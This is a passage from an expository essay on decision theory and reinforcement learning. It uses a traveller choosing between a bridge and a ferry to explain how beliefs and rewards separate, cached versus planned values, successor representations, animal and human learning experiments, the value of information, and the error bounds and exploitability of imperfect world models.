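| Ferry, then goal | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Ferry, then dead end | 2/9 | 4/9 |

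The goal has utility 1 and the dead end 0 in both cases. The bridge has desirability 0.8 and the ferry 0.5 under P, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 under P′. The bridge ranks above the ferry in both cases, and the ranking of all propositions built from the four rows is also the same. This is because a proposition's rank depends on the odds it gives of the goal against the dead end, and switching from P to P′ divides all these odds by four.

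Comparing the bridge with a coin toss for the goal would not show which beliefs she has. If P gives the toss a 0.5 chance of yielding the goal, P′ gives it a 0.2 chance, so under either she is indifferent between the toss and the ferry.

The general rule is

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[cD(A) + d], \qquad D'(A) = \frac{aD(A) + b}{cD(A) + d}$$

for any constants with ad − bc > 0 that keep the bracket positive for every A and the probabilities adding up to 1. Here a = 0.5, b = 0, c = −1.5 and d = 2. With only two final outcomes, one can put the whole change into the beliefs. If there were a third outcome of utility 0.5, the same formula for D′ would move it to 0.2, so her tastes would have to change along with her beliefs.

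*Probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this freedom with rotations of vectors. It represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is its desirability. Rotating or stretching all the arrows together preserves the order of their slopes, as long as every arrow still points to the right.

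This leaves less freedom than state-dependent utility does. Two equally desirable propositions always keep the same relative probability (the dead end by ferry is twice as likely as the dead end by bridge in both columns). *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to make the probabilities unique: allow utilities with no upper or lower limit, or take some judgments about what is more likely as basic data alongside the preferences. For the traveller, one such judgment is enough to reject P′. If she thinks the bridge is more likely to lead to the goal than to the dead end, P fits and P′ does not. An observer can ask her for this judgment but can't get it from her preferences alone.

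### When the agent does not know which state it is in

Savage noticed that a prize is often a chance to choose among several acts, as when a cash prize lets the winner choose what to buy. He proposed, as a first approximation, replacing each set of acts with its best member. The maximum in the Bellman equation makes the same replacement, but an agent can pick the best act for a situation only if it knows which situation it is in.

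Suppose exactly one of the two crossings is open today. An open crossing always leads to the goal, and a traveller who picks the closed one ends up at the dead end. Ignoring discounting, the states "in town with the bridge open" and "in town with the ferry open" each have a value of 1, because she would take the open crossing. Now suppose a coin toss decides which crossing is open. If a sign in the town shows which one is open, the lottery between the two states is worth 1, the average of their values. Without a sign she has to guess, and the lottery is worth 0.5.

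More generally, if she thinks the bridge is open with probability p and gets no further information, her situation is worth

$$W(p) = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

whereas averaging the two state values would give 1 for every p. A sign that is right 80% of the time would raise the value of the even lottery from 0.5 to 0.8.

Her ranking of lotteries without a sign violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. She is indifferent between the two states, so independence would require her to be indifferent between having the bridge open for certain and an even chance of either crossing being open. But she strongly, and reasonably, prefers the certain option. Independence still holds for her lotteries over complete histories, in which she has already guessed and either crossed or not, but fails for lotteries over states that leave her something to decide.

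Economists call such rankings *induced preferences* because they derive from what the person will do later. In the usual case, which Pope and Selten discuss, preferences over income streams derive from preferences over consumption, and it matters when the person learns what she will earn. Someone who may inherit a fortune next year has to decide how much to spend this year, and she would plan better if she already knew whether she would inherit. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) cites earlier work showing that when people must make such decisions before a lottery resolves, the lottery's utility differs from its expected utility. David Kreps and Evan Porteus treated the subject in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences* (1979). Earlier work includes Jacques Drèze's on consumption under uncertainty.

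A companion paper, *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979), analyses sequences of decisions by people who may care when uncertainty resolves as well as how. This adds another way to confuse belief with taste. If the traveller pays to read the sign this evening, she may want the information for planning, or she may just dislike suspense. Only the first motive would disappear if she had no decision left to make.

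State values therefore work as utilities for lotteries over states only if the agent learns the state before it has to act. A standard Markov decision process meets this condition because it assumes the agent always observes its state. When the agent can't observe its state, a modeller can restore the Bellman equation by making the agent's probabilities part of the state, so each state is then partly a belief. For example, the state "in town, thinking the bridge is open with probability 0.5" has a value of 0.5.

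### Goals before dynamics

Given these difficulties, one might define what an agent wants without mentioning states that still have a future. Bowling and colleagues do this by defining preferences over histories. They wanted to settle the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. They found that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy their five conditions.

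The traveller's goal fits this scheme easily. With γ = 0.9, the histories "town, bridge, goal" and "town, ferry, goal" each have a utility of 0.81, and the two histories that end at the dead end have a utility of 0. News of a flood leaves these utilities the same and changes only how likely each history is if she heads for the bridge. Multiplying 0.81 by the chance of success on the better route gives the town's value, which was 0.648 in Model 1 and 0.405 in Model 2.

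The environment matters when the agent compares policies. For Bowling and colleagues, an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces to the one that the second produces. A policy can't be better merely because of what it would do in a state the agent never reaches.

Some goals do not allow this separation, and in the following example a belief becomes part of the goal itself. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average speed score, provided that the average safety score is not negative. Route A averages 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, and route B averages 1 and −1. The company prefers A because B breaks the safety rule. Now suppose each route is mixed evenly with route C, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The mixture with A averages 0.25 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while the mixture with B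 averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the safety rule, so the company now prefers the one with B because it is faster. (The scores come from an example by Bowling and colleagues that does not involve taxis.) Whether a trip along B is acceptable depends on how likely the other trips were, so the company can't rank histories first and add probabilities later.

### Values in the way states are drawn

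The philosopher Aronowitz raises a different objection, which applies to humans and other agents with limited time and memory. Before anyone can assign rewards or probabilities, they have to divide the world into states and options, and Aronowitz argues that in humans this division is itself part of valuing. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. She no longer sees anything wrong with mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values in the way she divides up her options.

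The main alternative is that such divisions merely reflect values. A designer could build one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out, and give each the most useful map for its job. The first map would record the height of the hedges and the second would be a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's goal from its map, but the map would add nothing to the goal, because the designer derived the map from the goal.

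Aronowitz argues against this for humans, saying that people do not derive their divisions from their current goals. Some divisions come from general habits of perception, such as separating indoor events from outdoor ones. Others come from culture. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. Others, like Masha's, come from a person's past. Redrawing all of them whenever a goal changed would take a great deal of effort, so it makes sense that they change more slowly than goals do.

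The way the traveller divides up her options can affect her chance of reaching the goal. Suppose there are two bridges, a stone one that leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and a wooden one with probability 0.65. She knows this, but she plans by asking "bridge or ferry?" and then takes whichever bridge she comes to first. If each is equally likely to be first, her chance of success by bridge is 0.8, as in Model 1. If she had asked "stone, wood or ferry?", she could have chosen the stone bridge and had a 0.95 chance. Her reward function and information are the same in both cases, and so is a history-based account of her goal, as long as the histories record which bridge she took.

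The obvious diagnosis is that she has planned badly and should divide up her options differently. Aronowitz discusses a similar case, a man who always chooses what he thinks is best for birds but sorts windows by the number of panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. If he went on overlooking distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. He could then become consistent either by changing how he sorts windows or by caring less about birds. Conversely, on this view, someone who picks up from his brother a bird-lover's way of sorting things has some reason to start caring about birds.

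There is good evidence that these divisions persist and affect choices, but it is less clear that they are values. A farmer who moves to the city may go on sorting days into good and bad for haymaking after he has stopped caring about hay, which looks like a habit. Masha's question about lunch might also be a habit, since her feelings and considered choices all favour a secular life. It seems simpler to count the way the traveller divides her options as a third ingredient of her choices, alongside r and P. An observer who leaves it out will wrongly conclude either that she thinks the stone bridge is no safer than the wooden one or that she does not much mind ending up at the dead end.

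## What happens to state preferences when beliefs are updated

Suppose the traveller believes Model 1 and is about to set off when somebody tells her the bridge is damaged. She believes the news, so her probability of crossing by the bridge falls from 0.8 to 0.2, as in Model 2. Whether her preferences between states also change depends on what she keeps in memory.

If she is a *planner*, she stores r and P and computes values when she needs them. She replaces 0.8 with 0.2 in the Bellman equation and gets the values of Model 2, in which the ferry (0.45) is worth more than the bridge (0.18). So she goes to the ferry without having looked at the bridge.

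Planning takes a lot of computation. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes it as building a tree of possible future states and actions and searching it for the best route. With ten actions available at every step, there are ten billion ten-step plans.

An agent with *cached values* avoids this work by storing only the results. In the town, the traveller has a stored value of 0.648 for going to the bridge and 0.405 for going to the ferry. These numbers depend on her old belief about the bridge, but she has no separate record of that belief to correct. She may understand the news and even warn others, but if she chooses by her cached values, she still goes to the bridge.

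Cached values change through experience. After each step, the agent moves the value of the state it has just left towards the reward it got there plus the discounted value of the state it reached:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. Let α be 0.5, and suppose a friend drives the traveller straight to the bridge, where she tries to cross and ends up at the dead end. The bridge's value falls from 0.72 to 0.36, below the ferry's. But the value of going to the bridge from the town is still 0.648, because she did not make that trip, so she goes to the bridge again the next time she is in the town. Getting there lowers the value of the trip to 0.486, and failing to cross lowers the bridge's value to 0.18. Another trip lowers the value of going to the bridge to 0.324, which is less than the 0.405 for going to the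 ferry, so she takes the ferry the time after that.

An agent that stores a successor matrix comes somewhere between the two. Suppose the traveller keeps a row of expected discounted visits for each action she can take in the town:

| Action in the town | Visits to goal | Visits to dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the bridge | 0.648 | 0.162 |
| Go to the ferry | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Now suppose she hears that an inn has opened at the dead end, which raises the reward there from 0 to 2. Going to the bridge is then worth 0.648 + 2 × 0.162 = 0.972 and going to the ferry is worth 0.405 + 2 × 0.405 = 1.215, so she switches to the ferry at once.

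If she hears about the damaged bridge instead, the rewards stay the same but the matrix is out of date. Each entry is a total over several steps, so she can't tell from the matrix alone how a change at the bridge should affect that total. She has to learn new entries from experience, using the same kind of update as for cached values, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains. If her friend drives her to the bridge and she fails to cross, this updates the bridge's row but not the town's rows.

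Here are the values of going to the bridge and to the ferry from the town, just after the traveller hears each piece of news:

| Agent | Bridge damaged | Inn at the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.162 and 0.405 | 0.972 and 1.215 |
| Cached values | 0.648 and 0.405 | 0.648 and 0.405 |
| Successor matrix | 0.648 and 0.405 | 0.972 and 1.215 |

The delay is shorter if the agent keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading memory of the states it recently visited. With a trace, one failed trip from the town would change the rows for both the town and the bridge. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) estimated from reaction times that such traces play a large part in how people learn successor matrices. But a trace would not help the traveller whose friend drove her to the bridge, because the town was not part of that journey.

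### Experiments on rats

If rats stored only cached values, exploring a maze without food would not teach them where to go, because every value would stay at zero. Tolman and Honzik tested this with three groups of hungry rats, in an experiment that *Tell me why* summarises. Rats that found food at the end of the maze from the first day got steadily faster, and rats that never found any improved little. The third group found food only from the eleventh day, but then overtook the rats that had always had it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had been learning about the maze before they had much reason to show it.

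Dolan and Dayan describe a similar result with levers. Researchers trained thirsty rats to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution, and later deprived them of salt. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats that had worked for sodium pressed more than those that had worked for water. Before they needed salt, they had learned that the lever led to it.

A planner and an agent with a successor matrix could both do this. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) argues for the successor matrix on the grounds that latent learning depends on how the animal explored. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they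 were. The first group later learned fastest, and the second learned faster than rats that had not explored at all.

Two agents that have seen the same corridors should have much the same transition model, whatever order they saw them in, but their successor matrices can differ because a successor matrix records where the agent tended to go. When Menezes and colleagues simulated agents with successor matrices, exploring towards the future goal helped more than other kinds of exploration, as it did for the rats. The match with the rats is qualitative, and a planner that had explored some corridors more thoroughly than others might also show the effect.

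Tolman also reported that rats could take a shortcut they had never used, which would be better evidence of planning. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that this result replicates poorly and found little evidence for shortcutting. So rats store more than cached values, but latent learning doesn't show that they plan with a transition model.

The standard test for cached values is *outcome devaluation*. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. Finally, they count how often the rat presses the lever when it delivers no food. They withhold the food because the rat could otherwise learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, which would lower even a cached value.

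A rat that presses less in this test must be using what it knows about where pressing leads. Dolan and Dayan report that rats usually press less after moderate training but often keep pressing after long training, especially with a single lever, a single food, and rewards that depend on how much time has passed. They describe the same pattern in people. Tricomi and colleagues gave one group a little training and another a lot, then devalued the outcome, and only the group with little training responded less.

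In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers gave some rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put them off sucrose pellets. Other rats got ordinary salt and kept their taste for the pellets. When pressing produced no pellets, both groups pressed about equally. When it produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. Cached values should behave this way, since they change once the agent experiences the new outcome.

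Long training does not always make behavior insensitive to devaluation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports on rats that pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions. Devaluing the alcohol by letting them drink it just before the test still greatly reduced their pressing, as it had after 50 sessions. Some rats became more sensitive to devaluation over time and others less. The results may differ from those of other studies because these rats earned alcohol by the number of presses, while Dolan and Dayan link habits to rewards that depend on time.

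### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

Outcome devaluation changes a reward, so it can't distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor matrix. Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared changes in reward with changes in transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the basic task. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Suppose A leads to B and then C, which gives a reward of 10, while X leads to Y and then Z, which gives a reward of 1.

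Participants then see only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes. Either the rewards swap, so that C gives 1 and Z gives 10, or the transitions swap, so that B leads to Z and Y leads to C. Either change makes X a better start than A by the same amount. A planner would switch from A to X after either change, while an agent with cached values would not switch after either. An agent with a successor matrix would switch only when the rewards swap, because its row for A still predicts C after the transitions swap.

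Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. They still adapted somewhat to changed transitions, which suggests that people combine a successor matrix with some planning.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a larger environment with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. In a virtual apartment or a virtual bar, participants learned which of four paths led to the most cash or drinks. They then completed nine trials that began partway along the paths, where something had changed, before making five choices from the original start.

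Overall, the odds that participants switched to the new best path were about 25 times higher after a change in reward than after a change in transitions. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment hardly adapted to changed transitions. They switched paths about as rarely as they did by mistake in a control condition where the best path stayed the same.

However, when the researchers put a new reward on a path that participants had learned to avoid, participants adapted about as well as they did to other changes in reward. This does not fit the usual successor matrix. An agent that builds its matrix while following the best path expects almost no visits to the avoided path, so it should nearly ignore a reward there.

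Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a successor matrix that counts visits as if the person chose at random, combined with some use of cached values. (In the traveller's successor matrix for Model 1, the town's row would then have 0.45 visits to the ferry, not 0.) Participants could have built such a matrix early on, when the task made them try each path once. The main alternative is that participants planned but learned about transitions more slowly than about rewards. The random-choice matrix fitted the data somewhat better. People also chose about 50 milliseconds faster after changed transitions than after changed rewards, which would be odd if they were working out a new plan. But the data do not rule out slow-learning planners. More trials with the new transitions would help distinguish the two explanations, because slow-learning planners would improve and agents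 with a successor matrix would not.

If the participants were slow planners, their preferences matched their beliefs, and both were out of date. If they were using a successor matrix, they could have known that the transitions had changed and still preferred the old path.

How much people rely on a successor matrix probably varies. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) found that people mix it with planning in proportions that differ between individuals, and use it less when it suits the task less well. Musial and colleagues found no sign that high-risk drinkers relied on it more than other people, but both groups seemed to rely more on cached values in the virtual bar. In all these tasks, people had to discover the changes from a few trials. Someone told plainly that a bridge is damaged may find it much easier to plan a new route.

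### Expecting to change one's mind

Suppose the traveller gives Models 1 and 2 equal probability, and an engineer is about to announce which is right. Before the announcement, her chance of crossing by bridge is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the bridge has a value of 0.45, the same as the ferry, and the town has a value of 0.405. After the announcement, the bridge's value will be either 0.72 or 0.18, with equal probability. The average of these is 0.45, its current value.

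This follows from the laws of probability. For any hypothesis H and any set of possible reports e,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = P(H)$$

An agent's current probability for a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it might have after a report, weighted by how likely it thinks each report is. The same is true of a state's value under a fixed plan, because that value is a probability-weighted average over hypotheses. The agent can be certain that the value will change, but it can't expect the value to fall on average. If it did, it should lower the value now.

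The value can still be much more likely to move in one direction than the other. If she were 90% sure of Model 2, the bridge's value would be 0.234. The announcement would have a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.054 and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.486. Each change multiplied by its probability is 0.0486, so the expected change is zero.

The town is different because she still has a choice to make there. If she hears the announcement first, she can take the bridge under Model 1, for a value of 0.648, and the ferry under Model 2, for 0.405. The average is 0.5265, compared with 0.405 if she has to choose without the announcement. She gains 0.1215 because, without the announcement, either crossing has an even chance of being the worse one, and taking the worse one lowers the value by 0.243.

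In general, choosing after the news is at least as good as choosing before it:

$$E\left[\max_a Q(a)\right] \ge \max_a E[Q(a)]$$

Here Q(a) is the value of action a given the news. This is compatible with the conservation law because the town's value rises as soon as she learns that the announcement is coming. It rises to 0.5265, the average of its two possible values after the announcement. The gain comes from being able to use the information, and she can count it before she knows what the engineer will say.

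Less reliable news is worth less. If the engineer is right only 80% of the time, the bridge's value will be 0.612 after good news and 0.288 after bad news. These still average 0.45, but the town's value falls to 0.4779. News that couldn't change her choice would be worth nothing. For example, if the ferry had only a 0.1 chance of reaching the goal, she would take the bridge under both models.

Each step spent waiting for news also multiplies the 0.5265 by 0.9, so the traveller would wait two steps for a fully reliable announcement (0.426) but not three (0.384).

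To do this for a longer series of decisions, an agent has to plan over its own future beliefs. The agent in *Exploring replay* does so by building a tree of the beliefs it might hold after each possible action.

### Whether to welcome the change

The traveller's own reward function therefore gives her a good reason to let evidence change her preferences between states. She wants to reach the goal, and she is more likely to get there if she stops preferring the bridge when it is damaged.

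She should treat a change to her reward function differently from a change to her beliefs. If Model 1 is true and she takes a pill that makes her want to end up at the dead end, she would choose the ferry, which is more likely to take her there. By her present reward function, that would lower the town's value from 0.648 to 0.405, so she should refuse the pill. News of a damaged bridge would also make her prefer the ferry to the bridge, but she should welcome the news because it would help her get what she already wants.

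The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that the agent updates by the laws of probability and that getting the information has no other effects. The information can still lead to a worse outcome, since a mistaken engineer might send the traveller to the ferry when the bridge was fine. Some information also has other effects. Someone who dreads a diagnosis may prefer not to know it if she could do nothing about it, because worrying is itself unpleasant.

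The argument also doesn't give her a reason to accept every process that changes her beliefs. If the ferry company paid the engineer to call the bridge damaged whatever its condition, his announcement would be no evidence of damage, and she should ignore it because she would lose out by letting it change her mind.

An agent has less reason to welcome change if it has come to treat its old state values as rewards, which is a form of conflation. Suppose the traveller now gives the bridge a reward of 0.72 and the ferry a reward of 0.45, and no longer cares about the goal. Going to the bridge is then worth 0.648 to her and going to the ferry 0.405, whatever condition the bridge is in, so the engineer's announcement is of no use to her. She would also object to anyone changing the 0.72 to 0.18, because she would then go to the ferry, which is worth 0.243 less by her present reward function. For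 the original traveller, the same change would have corrected an outdated estimate.

If she keeps the goal's reward of 1 as well, she still responds to evidence, but less. The bridge is then worth 0.72 + 0.9p, where p is the probability that it leads to the goal, and the ferry is worth 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. She prefers the bridge until p falls below 0.2, whereas the original traveller's threshold was 0.5. Under Model 2, p is 0.2 and the two routes are worth the same, so the announcement would still not give her a reason to change her route.

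### How a means might become an end

An agent could reach this condition gradually. At first the traveller plans her route, but with repetition she comes to rely on a cached value for the bridge, even when she is not thinking about the goal. Dolan and Dayan describe a possible sign of such a shift in rats, which pause and look back and forth at a fork early in training and do this less as they learn. At this stage the traveller's cached value is only an estimate, which may be out of date. It would become a terminal goal if she began to judge outcomes by it, perhaps because she had come to enjoy reaching the bridge, or because she noticed how often she went there and decided that she must love it.

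Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose a mechanism that could do this. They start from theories of hunger and thirst in which an animal compares its current state with a desired level, or *setpoint*, and finds it rewarding to close the gap. They suggest that people learn new setpoints for things like financial stability and professional status. Someone might begin saving because she believes money will make her secure. Once she has a setpoint for her savings, each deposit is rewarding because it brings her closer to the target. Juechems and Summerfield note that people work hard to finish puzzles and climb mountains for no apparent reward beyond finishing, and that they sometimes complete projects they know will lose money.

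These examples don't show that a means has turned into an end. People may have liked finishing things, or feeling in control, from the beginning. And someone who adopted a setpoint because of a belief might drop it when she lost the belief. If the saver learned that her currency was about to become worthless, she would probably stop caring about the number in her account.

The habit experiments are not good evidence for it either. Some rats kept pressing for pellets they had come to dislike, but they pressed less than the other rats once pellets arrived again, so they seem to have been using an outdated estimate. A habit also may not involve wanting anything, as when someone absent-mindedly drives to the office on a Saturday without wanting to be there.

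A better test would let the agent experience many times that the means no longer leads to the end. A traveller whose cached value was merely outdated would give up on the bridge after a few failed crossings. If she still went there after a hundred, knowing that she would not get across, she would probably have come to value the bridge for its own sake, unless going there now brought her something else, such as company.

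## When the transition model is wrong

Suppose the traveller believes Model 1 but Model 2 is true, so the bridge leads to the goal with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. She expects 0.648 from the town and heads for the bridge. She gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 on average, while the ferry would have given her 0.405 on average.

The *value error* is the gap between what she expects from her plan and what the plan yields, or 0.648 − 0.162 = 0.486. The *loss* is the reward she misses by not following the best plan, or 0.405 − 0.162 = 0.243.

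An error in value does not always cause a loss. If the bridge's true probability were 0.6, she would overvalue her trip by 0.162 but still take the better crossing. Rawat and Rust point out that adding the same constant to every state's value leaves the best policy unchanged. Such an error can be hard to notice. With γ = 0.99, for example, values that are all 50 too high violate the Bellman equation by only 0.5.

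In the other direction, value error limits loss. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the loss is at most twice the largest value error of any policy. The factor is two because the agent may both overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. Suppose the traveller gives the bridge a 0.61 chance of success and the ferry 0.60, when the true chances are 0.51 and 0.70. She misjudges the value of each trip by 0.081, but by taking the bridge she loses 0.154 in value.

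### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the model is nearly right about each step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. For each state, the L1 distance between the true and believed next-state probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. The lemma assumes that this distance is at most ε in every state. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so it gives ε = 0.02.

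For a fixed policy, the true values satisfy V = r + γPV, and the values the agent computes satisfy V̂ = r + γP̂V̂, where P̂ is its model. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$V - \hat V = \gamma (P - \hat P)V + \gamma \hat P (V - \hat V)$$

Let D be the largest value error at any state.

- The last term averages the value errors of the next states and shrinks the result by γ, so it is at most γD.
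- In the term before it, the differences in probability sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from every value changes nothing. The true values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than R/(2(1 − γ)), so this term is at most γεR/(2(1 − γ)).

So D is at most γεR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

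With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.9. Values can range from 0 to 10, so an error of one percentage point per step can shift a value by up to 9% of that range. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a single misprediction can affect all later rewards, and the other because the agent may mispredict at every step.

Errors compound because each prediction starts from the one before. After one step, the predicted and true distributions over states overlap by at least 99%. Each further step can remove up to 1% of the remaining overlap, so it is still at least 90% after ten steps but may be as low as 37% after a hundred.

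The proof above is too pessimistic about this, because it lets the model misplace a further full percentage point at every step, without limit. Lobel and Parr keep track of the remaining agreement and get a smaller limit:

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same numbers, this limit is 0.826 instead of 0.9. The improvement is much larger at γ = 0.99, where the limit falls from 99 to about 50 on a scale of 100. No smaller limit is possible. With the original numbers, the value error is exactly 0.826 if an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 but its model includes a 1% chance per step of dropping permanently into a state with no reward.

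For the town, the lemma is useless. The traveller's error at the bridge has an L1 size of 1.2, which gives a limit of 54, though no value in the town exceeds 1. The lemma allows for an error at every step, but she meets hers only once. Rearranging the same subtraction gives an exact formula, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

$$V - \hat V = \gamma M (P - \hat P)\hat V$$

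M is the successor matrix for the true dynamics. At each state, the formula multiplies the errors in probability by the values the agent assigns to the next states, then weights the result by how often the agent will be in that state. At the bridge, the result before weighting is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.8) × 1 = −0.54. From the town she expects 0.9 discounted visits to the bridge, so her trip is worth 0.486 less than she thinks.

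### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the bridge and the ferry each give the traveller a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal, and her estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased, but she picks the crossing with the higher estimate, and three times out of four at least one estimate is too high. On average, she expects a 0.55 chance and gets 0.5. With ten such crossings to choose from, she would almost always find one she estimated at 0.6.

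*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. So far it has only disappointed her, because all the crossings are equally good. Suppose there is also a tunnel, which she correctly believes has a 0.55 chance of success. If she compares it with one uncertain crossing, she wrongly passes it over half the time, and her average chance is 0.525. If she compares it with ten, she nearly always passes it over, and her chance falls to about 0.5, so considering more options makes her worse off. If she knew how unreliable her estimates were, she could lower the high ones and take the tunnel.

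*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that the loss depends only on the model's errors at two plans, the best one and the chosen one. The chosen plan also tends to be one that the training data did not cover, because large overestimates are more likely for such plans. An agent's state values may therefore be least reliable for the states it most wants to reach.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots whose planners use a model to predict the outcome of a series of movements, and search for the series whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen movements would open a door, but the door stayed half open. On a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the researchers measured how well closeness to the goal picture separated successes from failures, on a scale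 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.94 for real outcomes and 0.54 for predicted outcomes.

The planner also received recorded demonstrations of similar movements. Averaging the 30 most relevant ones, without the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. The goal picture was a good standard for judging outcomes, so the problem was choosing by the model's predictions.

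### Errors that do no harm

By the exact formula, an error in the transition model does not change a policy's value if the policy never visits the state concerned, or if the error only moves probability between states of equal value. Suppose the dead end is two places, a swamp and a locked gate, both with a reward of 0. The traveller thinks that failed crossings end in the swamp, but they all end at the gate. All her state values are still correct, because the swamp and the gate have the same value.

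Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a standard for models. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if

$$r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v = \hat r_\pi + \gamma \hat P_\pi v$$

for every policy π and every function v in those sets. The model has to be right only where it affects these calculations.

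If an inn opens in the swamp and raises the swamp's reward to 2, the traveller's mistake starts to matter, because the swamp and the gate no longer have the same value. Adding policies and value functions rules out more models, until only the true one is left. Two suitable policies and five independent value functions are enough to do this in a world with five states and two actions.

A value-equivalent model therefore depends on the agent's rewards, since it can leave out any distinction that doesn't affect them. This makes r and P harder to separate. If the rewards change, the agent may have to relearn the dynamics, whereas it could have kept a full transition model.

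Such a model can be smaller. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, while limiting how much either could represent. In simple tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially under tight limits. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games, is similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that its designers trained its model on rewards, values and choices of action, and never on reconstructing what the system observed. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, for models that predict probabilities, the usual objectives for this kind of training can favour a wrong model even when the right one is available.

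Other errors change the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in the world. The paper proves that if the agent can mix its actions in any proportion, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the world does or ranks them all equal. So a model that wrongly treats some policies as equal, but not all of them, must also reverse the order of some other pair.

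Many of these reversals are harmless. Suppose the traveller believes the bridge has a 0.8 chance of success when the truth is 0.6, and is right about the ferry (0.5) and a raft (0.55). She thinks that taking the bridge 40% of the time and the ferry otherwise has a 0.62 chance of success, which beats the raft. The true chance is 0.54, so the raft is better. But she would choose neither, because she correctly ranks the bridge first.

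The paper therefore also bounds how large a reversal can be. With an error of one percentage point per step and γ = 0.9, one policy can't be better by more than 0.826 under the model while the other is better by more than 0.826 in the world. At γ = 0.99 this limit rises to about 50. An agent with a poor model may thus do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it cares about, as Nan Jiang and colleagues had already argued in 2015 for agents with little data.

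### Is the model or the planner to blame?

An agent can do badly because its model misled it or because it planned badly. Zhu and colleagues split the loss accordingly:

$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = [J^* - J(\pi^\circ)] + [J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)]$$

J is the true average total reward of a policy, and J* is its highest value among the available policies. The agent chose π̂ using its own model, and π° is what the same planning method would have chosen using the true model. The left bracket is the loss due to the planning method, and the right bracket is the loss due to the model. For the traveller who believed Model 1, the full loss of 0.243 is due to the model. If she had known about the damage and gone to the bridge from habit, her trips would have looked the same, but the full loss would have been due to the planning method.

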